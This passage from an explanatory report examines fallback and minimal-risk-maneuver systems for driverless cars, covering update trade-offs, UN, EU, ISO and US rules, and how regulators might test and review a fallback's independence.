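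Companies can fix driverless cars much faster if the software is easy to change. Zoox prepared an update within a week after one of its robotaxis started moving beside a fallen e-scooter rider. If a similar error were in a fallback controller's read-only memory, a technician would have to visit every car. At two hours per car, a team of 20 technicians working eight hours a day would need about 12 working days for 950 cars, the number of systems Cruise recalled. For 100,000 cars, the same team would need about five years.

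Until the cars are repaired, the operator must either keep them off the road or let them drive with a known defect. Regulation No. 155 adds pressure by requiring a response to vulnerabilities within a reasonable time.

A compromise is to make only part of the fallback permanent. The read-only part could contain the basic stopping program and fixed limits, such as a braking range of 2 to 5 meters per second squared. Signed updates could adjust the braking within this range, but an attacker with a stolen signing key could not raise it to 9 meters per second squared. Fixing a mistake in the permanent part would require a visit to the workshop, so engineers should keep that part small.

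The operator can also release fallback updates in stages, starting with a few cars that it tests at a depot, and never on the same day as an update to the main system. This gives it a chance to find a malicious or faulty update before the whole fleet receives it. However, urgent repairs take longer, because most cars keep the defect while the first few are being tested.

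## What approval rules require of the fallback

The UN's new regulation on automated driving systems, which has not yet taken effect, is the clearest on whether a vehicle needs a separate fallback. It requires a vehicle to be able to reach a safer condition after a failure and allows the manufacturer to decide how. A separate fallback is one acceptable way. UN Regulations No. 155 and 156 cover tampering and software updates but do not settle whether a separate fallback is needed.

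### Lane keeping and the EU rules

Many countries use *type approval*, in which an authority examines a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. *UN Regulation No. 157* sets the conditions for automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car in its lane but rely on a driver who can take over on request. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the UN lists 57 parties to it. According to *UN R157* (2022), a page on the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, a later version raised the maximum speed to 130 kilometers per hour and added provisions on lane changes and minimal risk maneuvers.

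India's draft standard for automated lane keeping systems (ALKS), published by the research association ARAI, appears to follow the UN regulation. It defines the fallback maneuver as a procedure the system performs automatically if the driver ignores a request to take over, or after "a severe ALKS or vehicle failure". If the computer that runs the ALKS fails, some other part has to perform the maneuver. The definition therefore suggests a need for redundancy, but it doesn't mention a separate component.

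The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how authorities approve the automated driving system (ADS) of a fully automated vehicle, which needs no driver. The current version dates from March 2026. Authorities approve the ADS rather than the fallback, so a buyer cannot tell from an approval alone whether the fallback has its own computer, sensors or power supply.

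### The new UN regulation

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules have two parallel texts because countries belong to different treaties. GlobalAutoRegs lists them as UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that use type approval, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, for a second group that includes the United States.

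Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on July 30, 2026. The draft counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. It would take effect on the date of adoption, around the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

The rules rely less on fixed tests than older vehicle standards do. A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists three main elements: the manufacturer's safety management system, monitoring of vehicles in service, and a *safety case* (a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough).

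GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes an amendment to the global version proposed in June 2026. Under the amendment, the manufacturer's safety case would describe how the system responds to failures, "including fallback operation, redundancy, diversity of systems, or removal of automated driving functions". Because the list uses "or", a manufacturer could describe a dedicated stopping computer like Safe Halt, a second complete driving system, or a main system that can keep working in reduced form.

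The texts also call the result a "mitigated risk condition". Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* says the requirements determine when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or where it stops. The vehicle should come to a complete stop with its parking brake on. It could stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the highway, or drive to the nearest parking spot.

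This flexibility makes sense because a car with a dead computer can do less than one that is merely leaving its mapped area. But it reopens the loophole in the definition of an MRC, since a car that can only ever stop in its lane might still qualify. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarizes an SAE proposal that addresses part of the problem. After leaving the conditions it was designed for, a vehicle would have to aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not it has a user who can take over. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the guidance was still a draft, due to go to a UN working party in September 2026.

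The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and developers of autonomous vehicles, quotes a more specific provision in the draft global text. What it requires after a collision includes "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent". This rule would have prohibited the Cruise car's second movement in San Francisco. The Alliance objects that in many places nobody with this authority will arrive quickly. This objection is fair if the car is blocking an ambulance, but less so after a crash like Cruise's. The rule prescribes behavior, so a car could comply with or without a separate fallback.

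### Straight stops and in-lane stops

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024), also known as ISO 23793-1, gives a more direct answer. It describes the MRM as "not a system, but rather a functionality within an ADS". The standard applies to light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5 and sets minimum requirements for the two simplest maneuvers:

- **Straight stop (type 1):** the vehicle brakes to a standstill and has to remain stable, but it does not have to follow the lane.
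- **In-lane stop (type 2):** the vehicle also steers to stay in its lane, within a set tolerance.

For both types, the standard covers operating speed, what the vehicle must be able to detect, control of acceleration and sideways movement, and where it stops. It also describes test procedures, including one in which a human takes over during the maneuver.

The difference matters most on bends. Suppose a car enters a bend with a radius of 500 meters at 20 meters per second and brakes in a straight line at 4 meters per second squared. It travels 50 meters, and by the end it is about

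50²/(2 × 500) = 2.5 meters

away from the path of the lane. A car in the middle of an ordinary lane has less than a meter to spare on each side, so it would end up partly in the next lane or off the road. At 10 meters per second, it would stop after 12.5 meters and be only about 16 centimeters off course. A straight stop is therefore much easier to justify for a slow shuttle than for a car on a highway.

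Under ISO 23793-1, the vehicle should stop in the safest achievable way, which is not necessarily the quickest. It may break traffic rules to do so, for example by stopping in a lane where stopping is illegal. Once the maneuver has started, the automated driving system (ADS) cannot return to normal driving automatically.

The standard omits two subjects that largely determine whether a fallback works. It leaves robust system design to other standards, such as ISO 26262. It also does not cover how the vehicle detects a failure and decides to start the maneuver, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible triggers. A car could therefore stop perfectly in its lane on a test track and still fail on the road because nothing triggered the stop.

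Like J3016, ISO treats a "failure mitigation strategy", such as Beyerer and colleagues' hydraulic stop, as separate from the maneuver. It treats collision avoidance as separate from both. According to ISO's introduction, collision avoidance runs independently of the maneuver and in parallel with it. City Safety might have worked this way in Tempe if Uber and Volvo had resolved the conflicts between their systems.

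### Which rules are binding

ISO and SAE standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Carmakers often follow them anyway because doing so is a convenient way to show an authority or a court that their engineering was careful.

| Rule | Legal force in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Binding for approvals in countries that apply it |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding for EU type approval of fully automated vehicles |
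| UN Regulation No. 185 | Not yet in force |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Takes effect in a country only through that country's own rules |
| ISO 23793-1, ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and SAE J3016 | Voluntary |

The last row includes ISO 26262's latent-fault metric. A manufacturer can miss the target for this metric without breaking the law, as long as no binding rule or contract refers to it.

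### The United States and China

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards instead of seeking type approval. NHTSA investigates and orders recalls if it finds a defect. No federal standard yet covers how well an automated system drives or what it does after a failure.

This may change. In January 2026, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked for opinions on the draft global rules. Countries in the 1998 treaty are expected to start incorporating all or part of an approved text, but can notify the UN if they can't. On July 31, NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) confirmed that the agency had begun work on performance requirements for automated driving. An opinion article in Streetsblog USA reports that NHTSA was speeding up this work in the same month it warned that driverless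 vehicles were repeatedly getting in the way of emergency services.

NHTSA already has some influence through exemptions, which a company must apply for if it wants to sell a vehicle that does not meet every standard. The agency can now attach operating conditions to an exemption and change them as the technology develops, so it could require a particular fallback from an individual company. But a robotaxi built from an ordinary car that meets all the standards does not need an exemption.

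Existing standards also contain a few design rules that affect how a vehicle stops. In 2026, NHTSA proposed removing the federal brake standard's requirement for manual brake controls in vehicles without a driver. According to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, the proposal would keep the required stopping distances and the ban on fully electric parking brakes that could stop holding in a power failure. The parking brake rule addresses a particular failure by restricting the design, but it only covers a vehicle that has already stopped.

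States control whether driverless cars can operate on their roads. California requires permits, which its Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend, as it did with Cruise's in 2023. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) describes new Texas rules that require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets, in response to robotaxis blocking first responders. These plans can help people move a stopped car, but they do not determine which computer stops it.

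China is developing its own national regulation. Its representative told a UN working party in January 2026 that the regulation was based on the draft global rules but had additional and more detailed provisions. These provisions could bring it closer to a design rule, but the session report does not specify whether any of them concern the fallback.

### The case for prescribing performance

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants rules that set a safety objective and let manufacturers choose how to meet it. Its members would pay for any extra hardware, so they have a commercial interest in this flexibility. But AAMVA (2026), which represents the state and provincial officials who administer vehicle laws, also prefers performance requirements. It praises the draft for stating what an ADS must achieve instead of specifying sensors or algorithms.

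The engineering evidence partly supports this argument. A rule requiring a separate computer would not guarantee separate sensors, power or updates. A manufacturer could comply by adding a cheap second computer that follows paths from a faulty planner. Requiring complete separation would prevent this, but it would also prohibit useful connections, such as the emergency path that lets Safe Halt reach a better stopping place. It would also impose the same costs on a slow delivery vehicle as on a truck traveling at highway speed.

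A performance rule has to be measurable, however, and the Alliance itself argues that several of the draft's requirements are not. For example, the draft requires an ADS to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" but does not define how to compare the two. It also requires that the ADS's driving "shall not cause collisions", which the Alliance considers unachievable as an absolute rule.

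### The case for prescribing independence

The case for independence comes mainly from engineers. Törngren and colleagues recommend a simpler supervising channel, and Kopetz's architecture depends on parts that fail separately. Uber's internal audit after the Tempe crash also recommended an independent braking system. These are design recommendations, and none proposes a law requiring every manufacturer to use the same architecture.

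Consumer Reports (2026) and AAMVA both call for independent experts to check the manufacturer's safety claims, but neither asks for an independent fallback. Outside review doesn't ensure that the fallback is separate, because an expert may approve a car whose main system and fallback share a chip. A company may also build a fully separate fallback that no outsider has examined.

The best argument for a design rule is that inspectors can check it. Nobody can directly observe that a car will stop safely after every possible failure, but an inspector can trace two power cables and confirm that they lead to different batteries. A rule about power supplies therefore meets the Alliance's own standard of objective, measurable requirements better than a comparison with a careful driver does.

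Regulators could also combine the two approaches by listing the failures that a vehicle must survive. For example, a car traveling at 80 kilometers per hour might have to stop in its lane after losing any one computer, power supply or data cable. An inspector could disconnect each part in turn on a test track. A car that ran both driving systems on one chip, with no other stopping system, would fail the test when the inspector disabled the chip. The manufacturer could meet the rule with a second driving system, a small stopping computer or a hydraulic stop that could follow the lane. The rule would not cover erratic failures or perception errors, which would need separate tests.

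### Evidence about a fallback that rarely acts

Real emergencies provide little evidence at first. The fleet of 1,000 robotaxis in the earlier tampering example would have about 44 main-system failures in a year. If the fallback handled all 44 correctly, we could be 95% confident only that it fails in less than about 7% of such cases.

Track tests produce results faster. About 300 successful stops in a row would show, with the same confidence, that the fallback fails less than 1% of the time under the tested conditions. But four speeds, three road surfaces and five kinds of failure make 60 combinations, and 300 stops for each would require 18,000 tests, or about 190 eight-hour days at five minutes per test. An assessor therefore has to accept fewer tests of each combination and ask why the manufacturer chose those tests.

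Proposed European Commission guidance, as summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), encourages manufacturers to explain which scenarios they used to test the fallback response and to justify the total number. The proposal removes references to statistical methods for choosing that number. This avoids a false impression of precision but makes it harder for two authorities to reach the same verdict on the same evidence. The Alliance similarly complains that the draft rules do not define how many scenarios are sufficient.

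A safety case can make up for some of the missing tests because it exposes the reasoning to criticism. Part of one might look like this:

1. **Claim:** if the main computer loses power at up to 80 kilometers per hour, the car stops in its lane without hitting the vehicle ahead.
2. **Argument:** the fallback has its own battery and radar, and can operate the brakes and steering without the main computer.
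3. **Evidence:** wiring diagrams, results from 300 track tests, self-test records, and a list of every part that both systems use.

If the wiring diagram shows that both power supplies run through the same connector, the fallback's independence is in doubt even after 300 successful tests, because none of them broke the connector. For a rarely used fallback, a complete list of shared parts may be more informative than another hundred successful stops. The assessor could also choose the next fault to inject without telling the manufacturer in advance. Under the draft global rules, each country decides whether to run its own confirmatory tests.

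After approval, the authority needs records of what happens on the road. Consumer Reports wants crash reports to show whether a relevant system failed, whether the car started a minimal risk maneuver and whether remote staff were involved. It also wants companies to report the distance driven, because ten failed stops in a million kilometers would be far worse than ten in a billion.

The UN rules may leave a gap in the reporting of unsafe stops. They require manufacturers to report a vehicle that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when needed. But in a comment summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE points out that the text does not require a report under this heading if the vehicle reaches the condition but stops in an unsafe place. A car that stopped on a railroad track could therefore count as a success. Regulators could close this gap by requiring manufacturers to report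 the location and duration of every fallback stop, which would also reveal needless stops and blocked roads.

The remaining dispute is over who reviews the safety case. The draft global rules require an independent review, but according to the Alliance they do not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance wants to allow internal reviewers sufficiently separate from the development team, partly to protect trade secrets. Consumer Reports warns that without meaningful independent evaluation, a safety case could become a paperwork exercise. An internal reviewer may know the system better, but works for the company that wants to launch it. The choice of reviewer matters especially for a fallback, because a mistake in the review may stay hidden until the first real emergency.
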